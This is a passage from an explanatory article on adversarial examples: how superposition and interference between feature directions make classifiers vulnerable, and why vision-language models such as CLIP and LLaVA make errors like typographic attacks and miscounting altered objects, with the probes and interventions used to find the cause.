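The alteration is 0.06 × (−1, 1, 1, −1), which has a length of 0.12. Class 1 still has the most evidence, but the network now outputs class 2. The alteration reduced class 1's lead over class 2 by 0.12 in evidence and 0.24 in score. The extra reduction in score came from changing the evidence for classes 3 and 4, which seem irrelevant to the decision. Class 3 points away from class 1, so adding evidence for class 3 lowers class 1's score. Similarly, class 4 points away from class 2, so removing evidence for class 4 raises class 2's score.

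With four dimensions, each class could have its own dimension, and the scores would equal the evidence. A change of length 0.12 could then reduce class 1's lead over class 2 by at most 0.12 × √2 ≈ 0.17, which is less than the original lead of 0.20. The other two classes are further behind. A larger change could alter the answer only by giving another class the most evidence, and the new answer would then be right.

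A new readout would not repair the two-dimensional network. The altered input produces the representation (0.38, 0.42), and so does an input with evidence (0.38, 0.42, 0, 0), for which class 2 is correct. Any readout would therefore give both inputs the same output. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the representation still contained the information about the bird.

### Changing superposition and robustness in small networks

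*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) connected superposition with adversarial examples in small artificial networks. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these examples, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features stored per dimension.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended this experiment. Its network compresses an input *x* of 100 features into 20 hidden units, *h = Wx*, and is trained to reconstruct all 100 as ReLU(*Wᵀh + b*), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each feature has a column of weights in *W*, whose length is about one if the feature is stored and near zero if it is discarded. The sum of the squared weights therefore roughly equals the number of stored features, and dividing it by 20 gives the number per hidden unit.

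Gorton and Lewis first varied superposition and measured robustness. They trained 30 networks on data that ranged from every feature always being present to each being present a tenth of the time. The rarer the features were, the more of them a network stored. Attacks could change each input by up to 10% of the average input's length, and they generally did more damage in networks with more features per unit. With the earlier paper's method of attack, the correlation between damage and features per unit was about 0.99. Making features rarer also changes the inputs being attacked, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make attacks harder and so hide the effect rather than create it.

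They then varied robustness and measured superposition. Networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per unit than networks trained on the ordinary inputs alone. In the pair they examined most closely, the average interference between features was twice as high in the ordinary network.

The arrangement of features also mattered. Vulnerability dipped when networks stored their features in opposite pairs, probably because a feature can then only push its partner's value below zero, where ReLU removes the effect. The four-class example has no ReLU, so its opposite pairs offer no protection. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than their number of features per unit would suggest, which Gorton and Lewis attribute to differences in how the features are arranged.

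### Inferring superposition in ResNet-18

Nobody knows the true features of a network trained on photographs, so researchers have to estimate them. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reproduce a layer's activations by way of a much longer list of numbers, most of which must be zero. Given the activations *h*, it computes

*z* = σ(*Uh + b*), and then *ĥ* = *Dz + c*,

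where σ is a function such as ReLU. The numbers in *z* are called latents, and each column of *D* is a candidate for the direction of one feature. Training reduces the squared difference between *h* and *ĥ*, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most latents at zero. A latent may correspond to a feature of the original network, but the training does not guarantee it. A sparse autoencoder can, for instance, split one feature among several latents.

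Gorton and Lewis studied versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one normally and the rest to resist adversarial alterations of increasing size. They trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' activations, allowing 8, 16 or 32 active latents at a time. At each limit, the autoencoders reproduced the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. They infer that these networks have less superposition, since an autoencoder with a fixed limit on active latents should do better when there are fewer features to reproduce and less interference between them.

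They defend this inference by saying they know of no other change that would reduce the error. Shi and colleagues object that nobody has tested for such changes. One candidate is a simpler representation. Eight latents can reproduce an image's features more easily if the image activates 5 features than if it activates 20, even when all the directions are at right angles, with no superposition. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs, so the robust networks may well encode less about each image. The ResNet-18 result fits the interference account, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiments in which the features are known.

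Gorton and Lewis also counted active latents for attacked images. In the last stage of ResNet-18, the average rose from 126 to 351 under a strong attack that takes many small steps, but only to 128 under the single-step fast gradient sign method. The first result is what one would expect if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. The second suggests that an attack doesn't need many extra latents in the last stage.

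### When robust networks have more features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but they estimated the number of features from how evenly the network uses them. If *p_i* is latent *i*'s share of the total activation over many images, the number of effective features is

*F* = exp(−Σ_i *p_i* ln *p_i*).

Four latents with equal shares count as 4 effective features. If one has 97% and the others have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing the number of effective features, *F*, by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In small networks with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the weights.

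Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced superposition in some cases and increased it in others, depending on the task and the size of the network. If superposition caused vulnerability in a simple way, adversarial training should always reduce it. When small networks had to separate only two classes, adversarial training raised the number of effective features to as much as twice the original. With ten classes, the number fell by up to 60%, though wide networks still gained features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deep layers grew up to fourfold. That growth disappeared when the network had a quarter of its usual width.

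Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while one without it must drop some. This contradicts the simple version of the hypothesis, but not necessarily the mechanism. Their measure counts features but not how much they overlap, and a network might store more features in an arrangement that is harder to exploit. The counts also depend on the autoencoder's settings, so Bereska and colleagues advise using them only for comparisons.

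### Predicting an alteration from the directions

Gorton and Lewis's small networks reconstruct their inputs. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied networks that classify their inputs instead. Their artificial task is a larger version of the four-class example. The right answer is the class with the most total evidence, so they could recalculate it after each alteration and count only the alterations that left it unchanged.

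Let *W_e* be the weights that turn the input into the representation, and *w_s* and *w_t* the readout weights of the original class and the target class. An alteration δ changes the target's lead by

δ · *W_eᵀ*(*w_t − w_s*).

For a given length of δ, this product is largest when the two vectors point the same way, so the most effective alteration is proportional to *W_eᵀ*(*w_t − w_s*). In the four-class example, *w_2 − w_1* is (−1, 1), and its products with the four directions are −1, 1, 1 and −1, the pattern used above.

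Stevinson and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, to compare this prediction with alterations found by projected gradient descent. This search repeatedly takes a small step to raise the loss while keeping the alteration within the permitted length. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random alterations scored about 0.

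The match is not very surprising, because in a linear network the gradient of the difference between two class scores is the predicted vector itself, so a search that follows gradients should find something close to it. The formula would also hold in a network without superposition. A search that used the network's scores but not its gradients is a somewhat stricter test, and the match still reached 0.55 with 90 classes.

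Changing the amount of superposition is a better test of whether it causes adversarial errors. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example. The next table shows how accuracy under attack changed as the layer had to represent more classes.

| Accuracy under attack | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
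|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Layer with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Some of the decline may occur because adding classes also tends to bring the leading class and its nearest rival closer together. In a further experiment that avoids this problem, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's evidence, as the formula predicts.

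### Interference patterns and transfer

The most effective alteration depends only on the overlaps between directions. If a second network has the same arrangement as the first but rotated, the overlaps are the same, and the same alteration works on both. A different arrangement can make the alteration useless. For example, if a second four-class network has the directions of classes 3 and 4 swapped, class 4 points away from class 1. The alteration removes 0.06 of evidence from each of these two classes, and the effects on class 1's score cancel, leaving it at 0.50. Class 2's score stays at 0.30 for the same reason.

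Stevinson and colleagues propose that correlations in the data determine how a network arranges its features, because it benefits from keeping apart features that often occur together. They trained networks from different random weights on three kinds of data and compared 45 pairs of networks for each. When the evidence for each class appeared independently, the networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of successful alterations transferred to another network. When classes appeared in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a circle and neighbours often appeared together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

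This explains transfer in more detail than the idea that networks learn the same features. All the networks in this experiment had to learn the same classes from the same kind of evidence, but alterations rarely transferred unless the arrangements matched. The 5% case also resembles the adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues found, which fool one network but barely affect its copies. Nobody has yet checked whether those bugs come from superposition.

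In image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues measured how class directions were arranged, but not how often adversarial alterations transferred between networks. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights had similar overlaps between classes, with "cat" closer to "dog" than to less similar classes. The overlaps were not consistent when training started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The resulting networks classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and their class directions were evenly spaced in an order that varied from run to run.

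### Vision transformers with a narrow layer

To test the account on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow bottleneck layer just before the readout of a ViT. The readout weights then serve as the class directions, so this test needs no sparse autoencoder. For each successful attack, they compared two lists of numbers. The predicted list contains each class direction's overlap with *w_t − w_s*. The actual list contains estimates, based on the gradients, of how much the pixel changes raised or lowered each class's score. They calculated the correlation between the two lists after leaving out the original and target classes, which would have agreed automatically.

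The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with changes of up to 2/255 per number.

| Dimensions before the readout | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, altered images | Correlation between predicted and actual effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

With two dimensions, an attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", much as predicted. With ten dimensions, one for each class, the correlation fell to 0.16, but the networks were still about as easy to fool. Their accuracy on altered images was 13.8%, compared with 11.5% for the networks with two dimensions. Interference between class directions therefore cannot explain most of the vulnerability of the network without a bottleneck.

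Stevinson and colleagues use the same accuracies to argue that vulnerability is not just a loss of capacity. As the layer narrowed, accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar damage fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, while accuracy under attack barely changed. This counts against the capacity explanation, but if interference between classes were the main cause, widening the layer should have made the networks much harder to fool. Other features could still interfere in earlier layers, which this test did not cover.

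Even the correlation of 0.89 should be read with caution, because a high correlation is easier to get in two dimensions than in ten. To a close approximation, both lists come from multiplying the same class directions by a movement within the narrow layer, and in two dimensions that movement can differ in only a few ways. The low accuracy of the narrowest ViT is less of a concern, because a ResNet-50 with the same bottleneck kept 94.5% accuracy on unaltered images and had a correlation of 0.80. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the ViT's correlation fell less sharply, from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

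Ordinary networks usually have far more dimensions than CIFAR-10 has classes, but they may not use them all. Stevinson and colleagues trained ViTs without a bottleneck and varied the weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights that tends to concentrate a network's activations in fewer directions. As they raised the penalty from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in a 384-dimensional representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A strong penalty can therefore create a bottleneck even when the architecture doesn't include one. However, the pattern was weak at 0.1, the setting used in their other experiments. The results also show that the attacks followed the predicted pattern more closely, but not that they succeeded more often.

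### Interference compared with non-robust features

Both accounts treat adversarial errors as a side effect of something useful to the network, which gains accuracy from fragile patterns in one account and room for more features in the other. Both also attribute the transfer of adversarial examples between networks to the training data. The accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues locate the fragility in the pattern itself, whichever network uses it, while Stevinson and colleagues hold that it depends on how a network stores the feature. On the second view, the same feature could be robust in a network that keeps it at right angles to the directions that matter for a decision, and fragile in one that doesn't.

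The accounts therefore predict different results when a network gets more dimensions but the same training images. If interference causes the errors, the extra room should allow the network to separate its features and become harder to fool. If non-robust features cause them, the network should keep using those fragile patterns in the images. In the ViT experiment, going from two dimensions to ten made almost no difference, which is easier to explain with non-robust features. But the experiment widened only the last layer, so it is not a decisive test.

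The relabelling experiment, in which networks learned to recognise real cats from pictures altered towards "cat", looks harder to explain by interference. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful for classification. The four-class example shows how this could work when the target labels are random. Altering a class 1 image towards class 2 adds evidence for class 3, but altering a class 3 image towards class 2 removes it. Averaged over the three possible starting classes, the effects on classes 1 and 3 cancel, while evidence for class 2 increases and evidence for class 4 decreases. A new network could therefore learn to associate evidence for class 2 with the label "class 2". Neither paper on superposition repeated the relabelling experiment, so this is still only a possible explanation.

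The two accounts may also describe the same process. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store. The preprint reuses the 100-feature network, with 30 features multiplied by 6 to make them robust and 70 multiplied by 0.2 to make them non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of sparsity tested. Ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

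The design made this result likely. The strong features were 30 times larger than the weak ones, so they counted 900 times as much in the squared error. By a rough calculation from the published settings, the attacker could make changes with a total length of about 1, while no weak feature exceeded 0.2. An attack could therefore overwhelm the weak features completely, and discarding them added little to the network's error. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which adversarial training was already known to drop more features. The experiment shows that the two accounts can fit together, but it doesn't show that they do in a network trained on photographs.

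Gorton and Lewis think that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues make the narrower claim that it is sufficient but not necessary. The artificial task supports sufficiency, because its adversarial examples appeared with superposition and disappeared without it. They argue that superposition is not necessary because an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change. That weakness may be superposition when a network is short of dimensions, and something else when it has enough. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for 3s and 7s also supports the claim that superposition is not necessary. It used only one direction, so no other stored features could interfere, but small changes to the pixels still fooled it almost every time.

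## An apple labelled "iPod" and a dog with five legs: errors of vision-language models

Adversarial alterations are usually too faint for people to notice, but CLIP also makes mistakes because of changes people can easily see. When researchers at OpenAI stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) calls this a typographic attack.

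A vision-language model's wrong answers can come from its image encoder, often CLIP's, or from its language model, and the evidence doesn't always point to the same source.

### How CLIP learned to read

CLIP's way of classifying a picture, by comparing it with a short text for each class, is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on those classes. If *x* is the image encoder's output and *t_c* the text encoder's output for class *c*, the score is

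score_*c* = (*x · t_c*) / (|*x*| |*t_c*|).

The texts thus replace the weights in an ordinary readout. Suppose the labelled apple has the representation *x = a u + b v*, where *u* and *v* are perpendicular directions for apples and iPods. If the texts "apple" and "iPod" point along *u* and *v*, CLIP classifies the image as "iPod" whenever *b* is larger than *a*. A paper label can make *b* larger than *a* if the encoder represents the written word much as it represents the device.

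Goh and colleagues found neurons in every CLIP model they examined that respond both to images of a concept and to written words related to it. They called these multimodal neurons. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, to drawings of him and to the written word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

Captions probably explain why CLIP learns such features. People who post a picture of a shop or a book often repeat the name on the sign or cover in the caption, so detecting the written name lowers the training loss, as detecting the object does. Pictures in which the writing names something absent are presumably rare, so training does little to discourage relying on the writing. An earlier version of CLIP, trained to predict the words of captions rather than to match captions with pictures, had similar neurons, which suggests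 that the exact training objective matters less than the captions. OpenAI also attributed the weakness to training on pictures and text together, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*.

To measure how often the attack works, Goh and colleagues wrote the same text in eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They classified the photographs with a linear readout trained on CLIP's image features. Before the attack, the readout had classified 74.2% of them correctly.

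| Text added | Intended wrong answer | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

These rates are not typical of arbitrary words, because the researchers had searched for texts that worked well. The readout never compared a picture with a text, so the writing must have changed the image representation. The features respond to a word's associations as well as its spelling, since "meow" is not part of any class name.

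Goh and colleagues compare these errors to the Stroop effect in people, who are slower and make more mistakes when naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. CLIP's processing time can't increase for difficult pictures, and it made a great many errors on this task.

### Attention heads that pass on written words

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced how written words reach CLIP's final representation. They took pictures from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and wrote the name of a wrong class on each. They trained two linear probes on the CLS token after every layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the written word. The object gradually became easier to decode. The word was hard to decode in the early layers, but the accuracy of its probe rose sharply in the second half of the network and was over 99% by the last layer.

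Each attention layer in a vision transformer has several heads, which compute separate mixtures of the tokens. Hufe and colleagues measured what share of each head's attention to the image patches went to patches containing text. The share was unusually large for a few heads in the second half of the network, and the word in the image became easy to decode only after the layers containing these heads.

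To test whether these heads caused the errors, the researchers stopped them from contributing to the CLS token. They went through the heads in order of their attention to text and switched each one off only if this improved accuracy on the labelled pictures. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one percentage point. Switching off at most about a tenth of the heads raised accuracy on the labelled pictures by 17 to 22 points in five CLIP models. The largest model improved from 61.9% to 78.6%. Its accuracy on the original pictures was 85.1%, so switching off the heads recovered about 72% of the accuracy lost when the labels were added. Some of the remaining loss may have occurred because the writing covered part of the object.

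The most text-sensitive head in the smallest model also responded to some of the unaltered pictures. The researchers found watermarks and copyright tags in these pictures, the same kind of marking that identified the horse photographs.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found such heads without class labels. They trained a model related to the sparse autoencoder to break down each head's output into latents, then collected the pictures that activated each latent. Pictures that activate an object latent tend to look alike, while those that activate a word latent may have only the writing in common, so they used the average similarity of the pictures as one score. A second score measured how much a latent depended on patches where they had added text. In the late layers, the two scores identified largely the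 same heads as processing words.

They then made the CLS token ignore all patches in the selected heads. The table averages the results over five CLIP models. The third column shows the mean over three datasets of typographic attacks.

| Intervention | Ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures | Typographic attacks | ImageNet-100 pictures with text added by an image editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 51.9% | 57.7% |
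| Hufe and colleagues' method | 81.3% | 66.9% | 71.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, picture similarity | 80.5% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, dependence on text | 81.1% | 72.7% | 76.7% |

Neither intervention retrained CLIP or gave it new information about the objects, so in many of the errors the representation must have contained usable evidence of the apple, but the word outweighed it. This resembles the Waterbirds result, except that these interventions correct the errors inside the network instead of at the readout.

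Writing on pictures of skin lesions also lowered the accuracy of a CLIP-based medical model by up to 22%, and switching off attention heads recovered most of the loss. Hufe and colleagues caution that switching off heads may not protect vision-language models. It keeps the words out of the CLS token, but models such as LLaVA also pass the patch tokens to the language model, and these tokens can still carry the words.

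### Different pictures with nearly the same representation

Other errors may occur because CLIP's encoder represents a detail weakly or not at all. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong et al., 2024) looked for such details by comparing CLIP with DINOv2, which learns without captions. Tong and colleagues searched two large image collections for what they called CLIP-blind pairs, pairs of pictures whose representations had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2.

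For each of 150 pairs, they wrote a question about a visible difference, such as whether a dog was facing left or right, and asked it about both pictures. People answered 95.7% of the 300 questions correctly. A model earned credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both pictures, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4V and Gemini scored higher, but GPT-4V was still more than 50 percentage points below people. The other models, including LLaVA-1.5 at 24.7%, scored below chance.

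A model can score below chance because it gets no credit for a pair of pictures if it gives the same answer for both, even though one of those answers is right. One would expect identical answers if the encoder's output was nearly the same for both pictures, but a language model that ignored the pictures would also give them.

Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine kinds, including orientation, number and viewpoint, and tested ten CLIP-type models on them directly. The models had to match two pictures with two descriptions, with 15 pairs for each kind of difference. OpenAI's original model matched 19.3% of the pairs, and the best model matched 39.3%. Larger models and more training data helped only with colour and an object's state. No model scored above 26.7% on orientation.

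The vision-language models LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to fail on the same kinds of difference as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. This fits the idea that they inherit CLIP's weaknesses, but the comparison has only nine points. The correlation could also arise because CLIP and LLaVA both learn from captions, which may rarely mention details such as which way a dog is facing.

Changing the encoder is a more direct test. Tong and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 that received DINOv2's patch tokens as well as CLIP's. The score rose from 5.5% to 16.7% for LLaVA and from 24.7% to 28.0% for LLaVA-1.5, so CLIP's encoder was responsible for some of the failures. But the improved LLaVA-1.5 still failed on 72% of the pairs, although DINOv2 represents the two pictures in each pair quite differently. Most of the failures must have involved something else as well.

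A similarity of 0.95 doesn't prove that CLIP has lost the detail. Two representations of length one with that similarity are still

√(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

apart. If left-facing and right-facing dogs always differ along the same direction, a linear probe could tell them apart. Features that many images share can also inflate the similarity. In one comparison by Goh and colleagues, pictures of two related words had a similarity of about 0.98, but it was only about 0.52 once they had subtracted the average over 10,000 words. Tong and colleagues also compared only one summary representation per picture, while LLaVA receives 256 patch tokens. Their pairs show that some visible differences have little influence on CLIP's summary, and it takes a probe to find out whether the encoder has recorded them elsewhere.

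### Information that the language model does not use

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared vision-language models with direct readouts of their own visual encoders on six visual tasks. In one task, a model has to choose which of four marked points corresponds to a reference point, such as the same part of another object. An experimenter can answer this from the encoder alone by choosing the point whose representation is most similar to that of the reference point. The vision-language models often did no better than chance, while the encoder readouts did well.

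Fu and colleagues then looked for the cause of the vision-language models' errors. Representations of the picture at every layer of the model supported about the same accuracy as the encoder, so the information was still present. Optimising the prompt helped only somewhat, so unclear questions were not the main problem. The models' choices resembled those they made without a picture, which suggests that they relied on biases such as a preference for certain answer letters. Further training of the language model improved accuracy the most and also reduced this preference. Fu and colleagues conclude that the main limit is the language model's ability to interpret the visual representations.

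Later studies find the same pattern in other tasks. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that image information stored in the language model's layers is good enough to outline objects and match their parts across pictures. Some of this information is more accurate than what the encoder supplied, but some makes the model's perception worse. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), four vision-language models failed to judge the slant of a surface from its texture. Linear probes could recover the surface's geometry from layers of their image encoders, but not from the initial patches, where the probe explained only about 3% of the variation in one measure of slant.

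One reason may be that the language model can use visual details most easily when it has a word for them. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) asked models to match objects or shapes across pictures. They did much better with things that have names, although probes found enough information in both cases. Teaching the models arbitrary names for unfamiliar shapes removed much of the difference, so they had evidently lacked a way to use the information. Training models directly on the matching task worked better still, so names are not the only solution.

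The language model also does not make full use of CLIP in ordinary classification. Mitra (2025) notes in *Enhancing Few Shot Vision Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* that models with billions of weights classify images less accurately than the much smaller CLIP and SigLIP. The form of the question may explain part of this gap, since GPT-4o's ImageNet accuracy rose when Kisel and colleagues gave it the list of classes.

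Neither Tong and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues show that one component is always at fault, because they chose different tasks and the components can make up for each other's weaknesses. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues restricted the exchange of information between patches in three CLIP-based models and found that the language model could compensate for weaker visual features. So even if further training of the language model corrects an error, the encoder may have supplied a poor signal. The prompts that changed models' preference for shape or texture also showed that an encoder can supply more than one usable cue.

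### Altered pictures of familiar things

The language model in a vision-language model adds learned associations about what a picture is likely to show. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of these associations with altered pictures of familiar things, such as a puma with five legs. They asked models to count the legs or other altered parts, and about 75% of the answers gave the usual number.

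They also asked five models a yes-or-no question about each original and altered picture, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models answered correctly for all the originals, but on average for only 25.11% of the altered pictures.

A model that always answered "yes" would also get a perfect score on the originals, so that score is not evidence that the models counted. But these models correctly answered "no" for about a quarter of the altered pictures and never answered "no" for an original, so they must have detected some of the changes. They seem to have a very high threshold for saying that a familiar thing is abnormal, rather than a complete inability to tell the pictures apart.

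Removing the background is a better control for counting because it leaves the altered object and the right answer unchanged. It raised counting accuracy by 21 percentage points and reduced the share of answers that gave the usual number by 41 points, so the models could count at least some of the parts that they miscounted in the full pictures. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background helps to trigger the expected answer. The encoder may contribute to this effect, since the tests on unusual backgrounds showed that CLIP's classifications depend on the background too. The background might also simply have made the extra parts harder to see.

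Relying on expectations is often reasonable, as it was with the cows and camels. Suppose that one dog in 100,000 has five legs, and that the visual evidence in a picture fits five legs 100 times better than four. The odds of five against four are then

100 × (1 / 100,000) = 1 / 1,000,

so "four" is much the better answer. If the evidence fits five legs ten million times better, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of five. A person who can see all five legs clearly is in the second situation. A model that answers "four" may have received weak evidence from its encoder, or it may have received strong evidence and given it too little weight. These figures are invented, but they show that an answer based on prior knowledge doesn't identify the component at fault.

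Vo and colleagues tested models available in early 2025, so their results don't show how often the best models of late 2026 make this mistake. But the general problem has persisted in later models. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) changed classic optical illusions so that the right answer changed too, and many models still gave the old answer. According to *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), models still have trouble comparing pictures. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports failures on spatial tasks in a group of open models that includes Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

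### Tracing a wrong answer to one component

Suppose a model answers "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog in a picture has. The easiest check is to show it the same dog with four legs, then ask the question without any picture. If the answer is "four" each time, the extra leg had no effect. This still doesn't show which component was responsible, because the language model would fall back on what it learned about dogs in training whether it ignored usable evidence of the fifth leg or never received any.

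The next step is to train a probe on the encoder's output for many other pictures of animals with normal and altered numbers of legs, then apply it to the dog. The training pictures should include altered and unaltered versions of the same animals, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising the species. If the probe detects five legs, the encoder has recorded them. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) extend this approach to the whole model. They train probes on the outputs of the encoder, the layers that convert its output for the language model, and the language model itself, then compare the probes' results with the final answers. A sharp drop in accuracy between two of these stages indicates where the information becomes harder to use.

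A failed probe is weaker evidence. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* tested 14 encoders, including those of ten current open models, and compared each probe with 1,000 others trained on shuffled answers. Even if a probe does no better than these, the information may still be present, because averaging the features over the whole picture can hide a detail that occupies only a few patches. A fifth leg is such a detail, so the probe should have access to the individual patch tokens. If it still fails with plenty of training data, while a probe on another encoder succeeds, the first encoder is the more likely cause.

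When the probe succeeds, an intervention can test whether the language model can use the information. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) used the model's own attention to find the relevant part of a picture and masked out the rest. This raised accuracy in several families of models without further training, so the encoder's output must already have contained the evidence for the corrected answers. An experimenter could direct the language model's attention to the dog's legs in the same way. If the answer changed to "five", that would mean the encoder had supplied enough information and the language model had underused it.

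Such experiments need a control without the picture. *Seen but Unsaid* cites work by Liao and colleagues showing that both probes and changes to a model's activations can exaggerate how much an answer depends on the picture. For example, adding a direction to the activations might make the model answer "five". If the model also answers "five" when the picture is blank, the change has imposed the answer and does not show whether the encoder recorded the leg.

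Most of these tests require access to a model's activations. With a commercial model that returns only text, an experimenter can change the picture or the question to test whether the extra leg affects the answer. If it doesn't, the cause could still be the encoder or the language model.
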